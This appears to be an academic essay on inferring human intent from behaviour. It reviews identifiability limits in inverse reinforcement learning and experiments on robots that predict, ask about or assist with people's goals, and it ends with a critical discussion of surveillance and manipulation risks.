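Economists who study choices over time usually adopt something close to the fresh-intent model. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this literature assumes the decision maker sees more than the observer does, so a definite choice looks random to the observer. This assumption makes statistical inference easier, but we could never confirm it from the coin tosser's presses.

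The committed person's intents have the same problem. Swapping the names "left" and "right" throughout the model changes no sequence, which is the naming problem that complicates scoring. Splitting one intent into two also leaves the sequences unchanged. Suppose half of the people who commit to the left button do so because it is nearer and half because it is lucky, and the researcher counts these as separate intents. Even an observer with perfect knowledge of the behaviour can only guess between them, so the best possible overall accuracy is 75 per cent.

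These cases are extreme. If each intent lasts for several steps and leads to clearly different actions, as in the red-blue example, enough long recordings will usually determine $\pi$ and $\zeta$, except for the names of the intents. But real tasks can contain similar ambiguities. Unhelkar and Shah describe two commuters on a train line with five stations, A to E. Alice is always heading for work at A or home at E. Bob is always travelling inbound to the centre, C, or outbound from it. When both travel from E to A, Alice has one intent for the whole trip and Bob changes his at C, but their recordings are identical. An observer with Alice's model would predict every move of Bob's trip but miss his change of intent. Other trips might distinguish them, for instance if Bob sometimes turned round at C and Alice never did.

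### Matching occupancy with intents attached

To reduce this ambiguity, Seo and Unhelkar include the current and previous intents in IDIL's objective. They proved that matching the expert's $\rho(s,a,x)$ and $\rho(s,x,x^-)$ is enough to recover the expert's model. In the button task, $\rho(s,x,x^-)$ distinguishes the committed person, who never switches intent during an episode, from a coin tosser who forms a new intent with each toss and so switches half of the time.

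The proof compares the learner with the expert's true intents, which the recordings don't contain. IDIL has to estimate them, and Seo and Unhelkar write the estimate as

$$\rho_E^n(s,a,x,x^-) = \rho_E(s,a)\; p(x,x^- \mid s,a,\mathcal{N}^n),$$

where $\mathcal{N}^n$ is the learner's model after $n$ rounds. The first factor comes from the recordings and the second from the learner itself. If the learner's model already has the right occupancy of states and actions, the product is just the model's own occupancy. The two sides then match perfectly, whether or not the intents are right.

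In practice, the Viterbi step uses whole recordings, so the order of actions matters. Suppose IDIL starts with the fresh-intent model and trains on the committed person. It labels an all-left recording "left" throughout, which gives far fewer switches than the starting model predicts, so it lowers its switching rate. But if it starts with idle intents, the presses carry no information about intent, so it gives every recording of the same length the same labels, and those labels never make the two policies differ. Random starting values will almost always break this exact tie between the policies, but they don't guarantee that the learner will move towards the intents the researcher had in mind.

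The difficulty disappears if every recording has true intent labels, and labels on some recordings reduce it. Seo and Unhelkar also trained IDIL without labels. Its return fell from 32.8 to 27.9 on MultiGoals-5 but hardly changed on Movers, at −68.3 compared with −68.2. They measured inference accuracy only for the versions trained with labels, so the similar returns on Movers are no evidence that IDIL found the same intents without labels.

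### Preferences and irrationality

So far, an intent has only been a label for a way of acting, but people usually want to know more than that. If someone keeps knocking over a cup, a helper needs to know whether that person wants it on its side or is clumsy.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

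Their first result is that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and output $\pi$ regardless. For someone who always takes the red block first, all of these pairs fit:

| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| To take red first | Competently |
| To avoid taking red first | By always doing the opposite of what would help |
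| Nothing at all | By following a fixed routine |
| To do exactly what they do in each state | By taking the action with the highest immediate reward |

More recordings can't narrow the list of pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, and every pair on the list predicts it correctly. A robot that tries to maximise the person's reward could therefore do very badly. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its regret (the shortfall from the best possible return) at least half as large as the worst regret any policy could have.

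Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't solve the problem. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns the simplest pair that fits into the policy. Other short instructions turn the policy into the pair with the fixed routine or the one with immediate rewards, so these odd pairs are at most slightly more complex than the simplest one. Reversing both planner and reward also adds very little complexity, so the pair in which the person wants to avoid red is about as simple as the one in which the person wants it.

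The softmax policy gives a compact example of this reversal. Let $d$ be how much more the person values left than right. If they press left 80 per cent of the time, then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}} = 0.8, \qquad \text{so } \beta d = \ln 4 \approx 1.39.$$

If $\beta = 1$, the person prefers left by 1.39, but if $\beta = -1$, they prefer right by the same amount and tend to choose what they like less. Inverse planners exclude the second reading by assuming $\beta$ is positive, which is sensible but not learned from the presses.

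Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the odd ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong each such bias is and what counts as a bias, which people judge differently between cultures and even within one person. They offer this claim about complexity as a conjecture, with mostly qualitative support.

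The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Human behaviour is complicated, so a reasonable pair could contain a lot of information and still be the shortest way to generate it. The argument may also apply too widely. One could describe the history of the universe with an empty starting point and a single "law" that lists every event, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

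I doubt these replies show that we can use simplicity to find out what people want, because neither deals with the reversed pair. Even if the reasonable pair is the simplest, its reversal is only a few instructions longer. A preference for simplicity then gives the right answer only a modest advantage, and no observation can increase it.

The result is much less of a problem for intent inference in the narrow sense. Someone who wants the red block will reach for it, and so will someone who wants to avoid it but acts against that wish. An observer can predict the reach without knowing which explanation is true. The problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe arises when a robot uses the inferred intent to decide whether handing over the red block would help the person.

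### What remains when the planner is known

Much of the work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes a planner, usually the softmax. This removes the worst possibilities but leaves some ambiguity. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that a softmax policy depends only on differences in value between the actions available in a state. In the button task with $\beta = 1$, rewards of 1.39 for left and 0 for right give the same behaviour as 0 for left and −1.39 for right. Someone who enjoys left and is indifferent to right therefore behaves the same as someone who is indifferent to left and dislikes right.

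With more states, the reward functions that fit the recordings differ by the same kind of state-dependent terms that EPIC ignores. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that no algorithm can use the recordings to tell two reward functions apart if both give the recordings the same probability distribution. Researchers can single out one function by adopting a convention, such as giving "press right" a reward of zero. This makes calculation easier, but it doesn't reveal whether the person dislikes the button.

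This remaining ambiguity is often harmless. Rawat and Rust describe a project that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Reward functions that lead to the same choices on the same roads produce the same recommendations, so it makes little difference which one the program found.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that a reward function needn't match the demonstrator's real intentions if an engineer wants it only to help with imitation, but must match them if the purpose is to understand the person. For three common models of behaviour, they work out exactly which reward functions remain possible and how far real behaviour can depart from the model before the inference goes wrong. They also cite an empirical study by Chan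 and colleagues, in which a wrong model of behaviour could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but a less wrong model reduced them. This is more hopeful than Armstrong and Mindermann's account, because it suggests that even an imperfect model of human irrationality is useful.

An observer could also make the weaker assumption that people are getting better at a task, rather than that they are already good at it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone learn. They prove guarantees for some methods and settings and show that guarantees are impossible in others. Improvement is still an assumption about the planner, but it fits a beginner at the workbench better than assuming near-perfect choices.

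### Information that recordings lack

A few intent labels can distinguish between models that no amount of unlabelled data can tell apart. If the coin tosser reports an intent at ten steps and each time names the button they then press, the fresh-intent model gives this agreement a probability of 1, and the idle-intent model gives it 1 in 1,024. Labels also show which name belongs to which intent. But relying on labels requires assuming that people know what they want and report it honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

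Knowing when intents can change also helps, as it did in the BTIL comparison. If the coin tosser's intent can't change during an episode, the fresh-intent model is ruled out. But knowing when an intent changes doesn't reveal what the new intent is.

A third approach restricts the possible models. Unhelkar and Shah (2019) argue that an artificial agent should learn a model aligned with the process that generates a person's behaviour, and that good predictions aren't enough for this. Their method learns an Agent Markov Model using partial specifications, which are things the researcher already knows about the behaviour, as constraints. They report that this improved their measures of model alignment.

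In the train example, a researcher might specify that one of the commuter's intents is "travel to A" and that it persists until arrival. This constraint excludes Bob's model, so it gives the right answer if the commuter is Alice but guarantees a wrong one if the commuter is Bob. It therefore improves alignment only if it is correct, and no recording of the trip from E to A could expose a mistake. Measuring alignment also requires access to the true model, which is easy to obtain for a simulated agent but very hard for a person.

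Varying the environment can separate intents that produce the same behaviour in one setting. If the red block is always the leftmost one, "take red" and "take the leftmost" produce the same movements until somebody moves the block to the right. The same idea works for rewards when the planner is known. Skalse and Abate credit Cao and colleagues with showing that combining several environments reduces ambiguity about the reward. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learner creates the variety itself by changing the other player's situation through its actions. A robot could similarly move a block and watch how the person responds.

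Observing behaviour in a new environment helps only if the remaining explanations predict different actions there. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player with a strong hand calls a bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. Watching her play when she knows his cards would separate these explanations if she is competent at whatever she is trying to do. If she might instead be acting against her own wishes, every hand remains ambiguous. Examining how she decides could help, since she would calculate from her cards in the first case and from her opponent's manner in the second. For a human player, the observer would first have to work out which brain activity represents the cards and which represents the opponent's manner.

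Finally, an observer can ask questions. In their 2018 report, Unhelkar and Shah had an algorithm generate 20 candidate models from recordings and then choose the question whose answer was expected to leave the least uncertainty about the model. A typical question is whether the hidden state can change when the agent takes a given action in a given place, such as boarding a train at C. Neither side needs to know the other's names for the intents.

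On the train line, when the true model was among the candidates, the algorithm needed an average of 1.7 questions to select it, compared with 3.0 when questions were chosen at random. In a harder test, the algorithm could ask four questions and had to generate the right model as well as select it. Unhelkar and Shah scored each model by counting the combinations of place and action for which it was wrong about possible changes in the hidden state. Asking questions reduced this error from 4.7 to 1.6 combinations on the train line, and from 7.1 to 4.1 in a simulated factory.

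The simulated agents always answered correctly, whereas a commuter may not know where they tend to change their mind. The score also covers only the places where changes can happen, so a model could score well and still have the wrong policy for an intent. A person could answer other kinds of question, such as which of two complete runs they prefer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out what several kinds of feedback leave undetermined and suggests that sources with different gaps may complement each other.

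### Intents missing from the list

All the calculations so far assume that the true intent is one of the candidates. When it isn't, the posterior can be both confident and wrong. Return to the red-blue example, where people who want red move left 80 per cent of the time and people who want blue do so 30 per cent of the time. Suppose that intents stay fixed and that somebody moves left 14 times and right 6 times while reaching for a cup. The evidence for red over blue is

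$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^{14} \left(\frac{0.2}{0.7}\right)^{6} \approx 500,$$

so the observer gives red a probability of 0.998. The number shows only that red explains the movements much better than blue does. If the model allows for switching, with a persistence of 0.9, the online probability can never rise above about 0.94 in this example, but the observer still names the wrong object.

The check described earlier, for actions that are improbable under every listed intent, would probably not detect that the person wants the cup. About one in five people who wanted red would also move left 14 times or fewer in 20 steps, so the recording looks ordinary. Over 200 steps at the same rate, it would stand out. Fewer than one in a thousand people who wanted red would move left so rarely, but the person would have picked up the cup long before 200 steps had passed.

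One partial remedy is to add an intent called "something else" that moves left or right with equal probability. If all three intents start out equally likely, the probability of red after the same 20 steps falls to 0.75, and "something else" gets 0.25. However, the observer then takes longer to recognise people who do want red, especially if they move erratically. The result also depends on the policy and starting probability that the researcher gives "something else".

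A related mistake is to be wrong about which options a person had. If a colleague's arm is in the way of the green block and the observer doesn't notice, the observer may conclude that the person didn't want it. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that errors about the available choices can sometimes be catastrophic.

Unlike IDIL, Unhelkar and Shah's 2018 method doesn't need a list of intents. It infers the number of hidden states from the recordings, with no upper limit. In all ten trials on the train line, it found that there was more than one hidden state. But it can add an intent only if the intent changes behaviour, so it merges two intents with the same policy. It also doesn't give the intents meanings, so a person would still have to label the third one "cup".

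Its questions can also reveal that the true model is missing from the candidates. This happens when an answer contradicts every candidate model, leaving none with a positive probability. The algorithm then generates new candidates that agree with the answers so far. An observer that only updates the probabilities of red and blue has no such way to detect a missing model.

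## What intent inference contributes to human-agent interaction

The third premise is that accurate inference of intent matters for interaction between people and artificial agents. If a robot infers that a person is reaching for the red block when they are reaching for the cup, the error affects the interaction only when the robot acts on it. For the premise to hold, better inference has to improve the robot's prediction of what the person will do, that prediction has to lead the robot to a better choice, and the choice has to improve the joint result or the person's experience. Seo and Unhelkar measured IDIL's inference but ran no trial in which a robot used it, so the evidence has to come from other systems.

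### Predicting what a particular person will do

Gupta (2021), in *Adaptive and Efficient Models for Intent Recognition*, studied only prediction. Seventy people each completed three search-and-rescue missions in Minecraft, looking for 20 injured victims in a damaged office building. Gupta's models predicted which room or corridor a person would go to next, and whether they would stop to treat a less seriously injured victim.

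| How the model makes its prediction | Next area | Treat the victim? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on simulated rescuers who plan almost perfectly | 56.9% | 61.8% |
| Trained on recordings of people | 71.8% | 74.2% |
| Trained on varied simulated rescuers, with a network estimating the person's traits | 72.3% | 82.7% |
| Trained on varied simulated rescuers, with a gradual search for the person's traits | 78.1% | 86.4% |

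The two methods that estimate traits give the most direct evidence about inference. Both describe a person with twelve numbers, such as how far ahead they plan and which victims they put first, and infer these numbers from the person's first mission. The network makes a single estimate. The search considers many possible sets of numbers, updates their probabilities as the person acts, and averages the resulting predictions. This improved accuracy by about six points for the next area and four for the victims.

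Gupta tested on 15 per cent of the participants, or about ten people, so gaps of that size could easily be due to chance. The traits also aren't intents, because nobody chooses to plan badly. Still, the results suggest that inferring a hidden fact about a person can improve predictions of what they will do next, though no one in the experiment received help based on them.

### When to help and when to ask

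A better prediction is worth something to the robot only if it changes what the robot does. Suppose a robot can fetch the tool that it thinks a person needs. Correct help is worth 1. Wrong help costs 3, because the person has to stop and undo it. The robot can also ask first, which costs 0.2 and always gets the right answer. If the robot's guess is right with probability $p$, its options are worth

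$$V_{\text{act}} = p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3, \qquad V_{\text{ask}} = 1 - 0.2 = 0.8, \qquad V_{\text{nothing}} = 0.$$

Acting without asking is better than doing nothing only if $p$ is above 0.75, and better than asking only if $p$ is above 0.95. IDIL's accuracy on the human recordings of Movers is 0.60. At that value of $p$, acting is worth −0.6, so a robot that acted on every such guess would be worse than having no robot.

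The robot has no information about how often it is right, so it has to rely on its stated probability. The table compares four observers for a robot that follows the rule above.

| Observer | Accuracy | Stated probability | What the robot does | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, equally unsure every time | 80% | 0.80 | always asks | 0.80 |
| Calibrated, separates easy cases from hard ones | 80% | 0.99 in half of the cases, 0.61 in the rest | acts on the easy cases and asks about the others | 0.88 |
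| Overconfident | 80% | 0.97 | always acts | 0.20 |
| More accurate but overconfident | 90% | 0.97 | always acts | 0.60 |

The observer with 90 per cent accuracy is less useful than either calibrated observer with 80 per cent. Usefulness therefore depends on accuracy, calibration and the ability to tell easy cases from hard ones.

The example also shows a limit on what inference can contribute. A robot that always asks scores 0.8 without inferring anything, and a robot with perfect inference scores 1. When people can answer reliably and with little effort, even perfect inference only avoids the penalty for asking. Inference is worth much more when the person has no time to answer, as in surgery or driving.

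People don't always answer, though, and robots sometimes mishear. Unhelkar, Li and Shah (2020), in *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, give their robot a model in which a person answers with probability 0.9, and the answer it receives is correct with probability 0.9. If the robot in the example does whatever it hears, and does nothing when it hears no answer, asking is worth

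$$-0.2 + 0.9\,(0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 3) = 0.34.$$

Acting unasked then beats asking above a probability of about 0.84, instead of 0.95.

Their system, CommPlan, makes this kind of decision during a task. In their experiment, 15 people made sandwiches while a robot arm filled cups at the same table. The robot could ask the person a question, announce its own plan, or request that the person work somewhere else. They compared CommPlan with a silent robot and with one that followed rules written by a developer, such as asking a question when every subgoal had a probability below 35 per cent.

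| Robot | Team reward | Time in seconds | Messages from the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292 | 95.4 | 0 |
| Developer's rules | −312 | 98.7 | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236 | 88.4 | 5.4 |

CommPlan earned a significantly better reward than either of the other two robots. The differences in time could be due to chance, and participants' ratings of the robots did not differ significantly. All three robots started with the same learned model of human behaviour and made much the same inferences, so the experiment mainly tests the robot's choices. The robot with the developer's rules sent nearly as many messages as CommPlan, but it sent them at the wrong moments and did no better than the silent robot, even though it could infer roughly what the person was doing.

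A robot can also help by degrees. In the experiments by Jain and Argall, a robot arm mixes its own command, $u_r$, with the person's joystick command, $u_h$:

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_h + \alpha\,u_r.$$

The share $\alpha$ is zero until the leading goal is ahead by more than the 30-point margin mentioned earlier, and it reaches its maximum of 0.7 at a 90-point lead. With only two goals, a 90-point lead means the leading goal has a probability of 0.95, which is also the threshold in the invented example. Mistakes do less harm when help is partial, because the person can still steer against it.

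### Better models and better plans

Before introducing CommPlan, Unhelkar, Li and Shah tested how much the model of the person matters. Their 2019 paper, *Semi-Supervised Learning of Decision-Making Models for Human-Robot Collaboration*, presents AdaCoRL, a system that learns an Agent Markov Model of the person and passes it to a planner. The planner treats the person's current subgoal as a hidden part of the state and searches for the robot actions with the best expected result.

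Nine people made sandwiches while a robot tried three times to hand them a missing ingredient. To succeed, it had to predict where the person would be and when. Each participant worked with three versions of the robot, in random order. The versions used the same planning method and differed only in their model of the person.

| Model of the person | Successful handovers out of three |
|---|---|
| Learned from data with a quarter of the sequences labelled, plus a developer's knowledge of the task | 2.9 |
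| Written by hand | 2.2 |
| Learned from fully labelled data | 1.4 |

The differences were statistically significant and nothing else about the robot changed, so this is good evidence that a better model of a person can improve joint results. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from inferring the subgoal correctly, since the models also differ in what they predict once the subgoal is known. However, Unhelkar and colleagues report that failures in their simulations came from identifying the person's subgoal wrongly or too late.

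Information from a developer helped, such as which subgoals can follow one another and the minimum time each activity takes. Having fewer labels did not help by itself. In simulation, a version with a quarter of the labels but without the developer's information managed 1.4 handovers, the same as the fully labelled version. The training data contained only some of the orders in which people make sandwiches, and the fully labelled model may have learned those orders too rigidly.

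A more accurate model also doesn't guarantee a better plan. In a simulated task where the robot poured drinks beside the person, the hand-written model had no error on the researchers' measure and earned an average reward of −214. A learned model with small errors did better, earning −185. The gap is small compared with the margins of error, which were over 20 for each. A plausible reason for it is that the simulated people finished each activity within a fixed time, which no version of the model could represent, so even the hand-written model left out something that affected the plan. Unhelkar and colleagues warn that two nearly identical models can lead to very different robot behaviour.

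### Helping before the intent is clear

A robot doesn't always need to settle on one intent. If the red and green blocks are both on the left, moving left helps whichever the person wants. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, use this idea to help people steer a robot arm. Their robot chooses the action $a$ with the lowest expected cost over all the possible goals:

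$$\min_a \sum_g p(g)\, Q_g(x, u, a),$$

where $x$ is the position of the arm, $u$ is the person's command, and $Q_g$ is the cost of acting that way and then continuing towards goal $g$. They compared it with a blending method that helps only once it is confident enough about a single goal.

In the first experiment, ten people with experience in robotics picked up a canteen, a block and a glass. The expected-cost method was significantly faster and needed less joystick movement, but people felt significantly more in control with blending. One participant said of the expected-cost method, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". Participants also leaned toward blending when asked which system they preferred, with an average of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (expected cost), although that preference wasn't statistically significant.

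Better inference might not have changed that participant's mind. Javdani and colleagues took a recorded attempt by someone who preferred blending and calculated what the robot would have done if it had known the goal from the start. The person's commands sometimes opposed that help as well. The robot would have gone for the right object, but in a way the person didn't like. Intent, as used here, includes how to pursue a goal as well as which goal to pursue, and a list of three objects covers only the goal.

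In the next experiment, 23 participants used a joystick to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The expected-cost method succeeded significantly more often than blending or unaided control. It also had a slightly higher success rate than a fully autonomous robot, though that difference could be due to chance. The autonomous robot chose the bite itself, so it could score well on speed and success while ignoring which bite the person wanted.

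These experiments compare ways of acting under uncertainty, and they don't isolate the effect of inference. The blending robot also computed its confidence only from the distance to the nearest target, so the two robots differed in more than one way.

### Where inference was the cause

*Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) comes closest to isolating what intent inference contributes. Each participant worked with a virtual robot to finish five or six on-screen tasks as quickly as possible. Either could do some tasks alone, but others needed both at once. When the participant clicked on a task, a figure on the screen travelled to it along a curved path.

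Every robot used the same program to divide up the remaining tasks, but they learned the person's goal at different times:

- The fixed robot never received the goal, and changed its plan only when the plan became impossible.
- The reactive robot received the goal when the person reached it.
- The predictive robot received it, or inferred it, while the person was still on the way.

For half of the participants, the predictive robot received the click, which amounts to perfect inference. For the other half, it inferred the goal from the figure's movement, using the softmax model of a roughly efficient person. The click also provides a true label for the goal, because it is the participant's choice of where to go.

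In both groups, a robot that anticipated the person's goal was significantly better than one that did not. The team finished sooner, the robot completed a larger share of the tasks, and participants preferred working with it. Since the robots planned in the same way, the benefit came from knowing the goal earlier. Inference errors removed some of this benefit, making the team slower and lowering the ratings.

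According to Gupta, the inference in this experiment was wrong 25 to 40 per cent of the time, yet people found the robot almost as helpful as the one with perfect information. Mistakes mattered less here than in the tool example, with its 95 per cent threshold, because a virtual robot that sets off towards the wrong task can turn round a moment later. If the penalty for wrong help were 0.2 instead of 3, acting on a guess with a 70 per cent chance of being right would have an expected value of 0.64. Whether 70 per cent accuracy is good enough can't be judged without knowing the penalty for errors.

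In the experiment, a program drew the figure's path, so the robot was not tested on real human movement, with its hesitations and detours. Liu and colleagues also chose the 15 layouts from a large random set because their simulations predicted a clear difference between the reactive and predictive robots. The choice of robot would probably matter less in ordinary layouts.

Jain and Argall ran a similar comparison with a real robot arm and 12 novices. They kept the blending rule the same and changed only the inference. One version used the distance to each goal, and the other also used the direction in which the person pushed the joystick. The second version was more accurate, and people finished significantly faster with it. They also switched joystick modes less often, but that difference wasn't significant.

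The conclusion is weaker than the design suggests, because participants appear to have used the less accurate version before the more accurate one. By then they had done the tasks without help and once with it, so practice could explain part of the gain. Reversing the order for half the participants would have settled this.

### Inferring what people wrongly believe

Sometimes a person's actions are misleading because the person misunderstands the machine. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) study this in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* using Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Beginners seem to underestimate gravity and often crash. An observer who assumed that they understood the physics might conclude that they meant to crash.

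The method first learns what physics the player seems to expect, written $T_\phi$. It does this from attempts at nine landing sites where the goal is known. Several sites are necessary because a single one leaves an absurd explanation open, in which the player believes that every action leads straight to the flags. The intent is then the position that the player expects to reach next. The system replaces the player's action, $a^h$, with whichever action really leads there:

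$$a_t = \arg\min_a D_{KL}\big(T_\phi(\cdot \mid s_t, a^h_t)\,\big\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s_t, a)\big),$$

where $T_{\text{real}}$ is the game's actual physics and $D_{KL}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ.

Twelve people played with and without this help. With it, they landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which could be chance. One would hope for this contrast from a system that sometimes overrides people's actions to serve their intentions. Participants also enjoyed the game more, rating their enjoyment 5.92 with the help and 3.92 without it.

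The study compares help with no help, so it can't show how much the inferred beliefs contributed. The help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes. A third condition that only slowed the craft by the same amount would separate the two explanations.

Reddy and colleagues also ran simulations in which a person's actions were sensible given their mistaken beliefs. The usual approach, which assumes correct beliefs, failed to learn the simulated person's goals. Estimating goals and beliefs together worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first from tasks with known goals. This agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make. A few tasks with known goals supply some of the missing information.

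### More recent systems

The more recent work covers more complicated tasks but isolates inference less well. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* tests MIMIC in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, MIMIC and its partner earned an average reward of 151.8, compared with 115.8 for behavioural cloning. In a layout where the two cooks have different advantages, the figures were 227.6 and 215.8.

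The partner in these games was a program standing in for a person, so the scores don't show that people would find MIMIC easier to work with. They also don't show a benefit from inferring the partner's intent, because MIMIC's "inner speech", a code learned from written descriptions of behaviour, guides the agent's own actions. The code might make the agent more predictable or just better at cooking. In a separate robot task, the researchers replaced the inner speech with random codes, which still did better than plain cloning, though not as well as MIMIC. Part of MIMIC's advantage may therefore not depend on what the code means.

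Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) did test their assistant with people, in *AssistanceZero*. The assistant helps a person build in Minecraft without being told what the building should look like, and must infer this from the blocks the person places and removes. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, far too many to list as IDIL does. The assistant plans using a neural network's predictions of the person's actions and the unknown reward. With its help, participants needed significantly fewer actions to finish a building. Because the assistant infers and plans as one system, this result doesn't show how much inference and planning each contributed.

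Seo, Unhelkar and colleagues (2025) have moved closer to interaction with *Socratic*, an automated coach that monitors two people working together and intervenes when they no longer seem to share the same understanding of the task. It improved team performance in two experiments with pairs of people. This is encouraging for the line of research that produced IDIL, but good advice and good timing may have contributed to the improvement as well as good inference.

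### Can agents coordinate without inferring intent?

Some agents coordinate well with people without being given a model of intent. Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents to play Overcooked. Agents that practised with a model cloned from human play did better with real people than agents that practised only with copies of themselves. Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, then trained an agent without recordings of human play. Their method, fictitious co-play, uses varied artificial partners, including earlier, less skilled versions of each. The agent trained this way scored higher with people than one that had practised with a model cloned from human play.

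These results rule out the strongest version of the third premise, that an agent needs an explicit estimate of intent to work well with people, but they don't show that intent is irrelevant. An agent that has met many kinds of partner may learn to respond differently to someone heading for the onions and someone heading for the plates, which is a form of inference even without an explicit estimate. In a small kitchen, a partner's position and what they are carrying may also reveal most of what the agent needs to know.

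An explicit estimate of intent has practical advantages over an implicit one. Unhelkar and colleagues point out that methods without a model of the person often need a prohibitive amount of experience. An explicit probability also lets an engineer change the robot's behaviour without retraining it. In the tool example, if a new gripper reduces the penalty for wrong help from 3 to 1, the threshold for acting unasked drops from 0.95 to 0.90. An agent that learned when to help by practising would have to practise again with the new penalty. An explicit estimate also matters for asking questions, because a robot can ask "Do you want the wrench?" only if it represents the wrench as a possible intent.

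### When help changes the intent

Most inference scores come from recordings of people acting without help, and people behave differently when they are helped. In the grasping experiment, some participants stopped steering in directions that the robot already handled and gave only enough input to correct it. In Lunar Lander, players went from 18 actions per minute without help to 84 with it. A model trained on unassisted behavior would assign a low probability to either pattern.

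A robot's help can also distort the evidence it uses to infer intent. In the red-blue example, where a leftward movement favours red by 0.8 to 0.3, suppose the robot gives red a probability of 0.60 and starts moving the person's hand to the left. If it treats each movement as the person's own choice, the probability of red rises to 0.80, then 0.91, then 0.97. After three steps the probability is high enough for the robot to act unasked, although the person chose none of the movements.

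Javdani and colleagues avoid this loop by updating the probabilities only from the person's commands, never from the arm's resulting movement. That works with a joystick because the person's commands are recorded separately from the arm's movement. It is harder when a robot and a person carry a table together, because the robot would have to work out which of them caused each movement.

The person may also actually change their mind in response to the robot. If the robot brings the blue block, someone who wanted red may take the blue one to be polite or to save time. An observer who sees the person take blue would then score the robot's inference as correct. AdaCoRL's model allows for this influence by letting the person's next subgoal depend on what the robot does. IDIL could do the same if the state included the robot's action, but the training data would need examples of people responding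 to help. CommPlan had no recordings of people responding to the robot's messages, so that part of its model was written by hand.

A fair test would measure inference during assistance, with labels that the robot's actions can't easily influence. In the feeding experiment, for example, participants named the bite they wanted before they began to steer. Their answers record what they intended at the start but wouldn't reflect a later change of mind.

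### The same inference in other hands

A system that can infer which tool a worker needs can also be used by an employer to predict which workers are about to take a break. The worker needn't cooperate or even know, since the inference uses ordinary movements. Both uses rely on the same calculations, and a more accurate system is better at both.

Precision is low for rare intents. If one shopper in 1,000 intends to steal, and a camera system flags 90 per cent of those shoppers but also 5 per cent of everyone else, fewer than 2 per cent of the people it flags intend to steal. The threshold for acting should be far higher than for a helpful robot, because a mistake here leads to an innocent person being accused rather than someone losing a few seconds. The person who sets the threshold is also not the one harmed by the mistake.

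Manipulation also requires a model of how people respond to influence, and CommPlan has one. Its planner estimates how likely a person is to follow a request, and chooses messages partly by their effect on what the person does next. This was harmless in the experiment because the robot spoke openly and the planner maximised the team's reward. If a company replaced that reward with its own profit, the same planner would favour whichever message made a customer spend more. The method of Reddy and colleagues could also help or harm people, since a system that infers a person's false beliefs can correct or exploit them.

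One could reply that skilled salespeople already read intentions and the law mostly tolerates it, but a salesperson talks to one customer at a time and forgets most of them. I think the objection succeeds against treating intent inference as good in itself, but not against using it in a robot that hands over tools. Its designers can delete the inferred intents after the task, show the current one to the worker, and let the worker switch the inference off. None of these measures would make the handovers much worse, so an employer who resists them probably wants the data for something else.

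### When the observed party is an AI agent

The artificial agents in earlier sections mostly stood in for people, but some work studies the agents themselves. Gupta describes Machine Theory of Mind, a network by Rabinowitz and colleagues that learns to predict artificial agents by watching many of them. One part summarises an agent's past behaviour, another summarises what it has done in the current episode, and a third combines the two to predict what it will do next. Because the network doesn't start from an assumption about how agents plan, it needs a lot of data, and it was trained on thousands of agents' trajectories.

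An artificial agent also allows tests that would be impossible with a person. MIMIC gave its agent a written description of a way to move a box, so the intended behavior was known in advance. The language model GPT-4o then rated how well the agent's movement matched the description, and the average ratings were between 3.8 and 4.4 out of 5. These ratings would be more informative alongside ratings for deliberately mismatched descriptions, since GPT-4o might give those a 4 as well.

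An artificial agent also makes it easier to separate intents that look alike by varying the environment. A researcher can restart the agent from exactly the same state and move the red block a hundred times with little effort.

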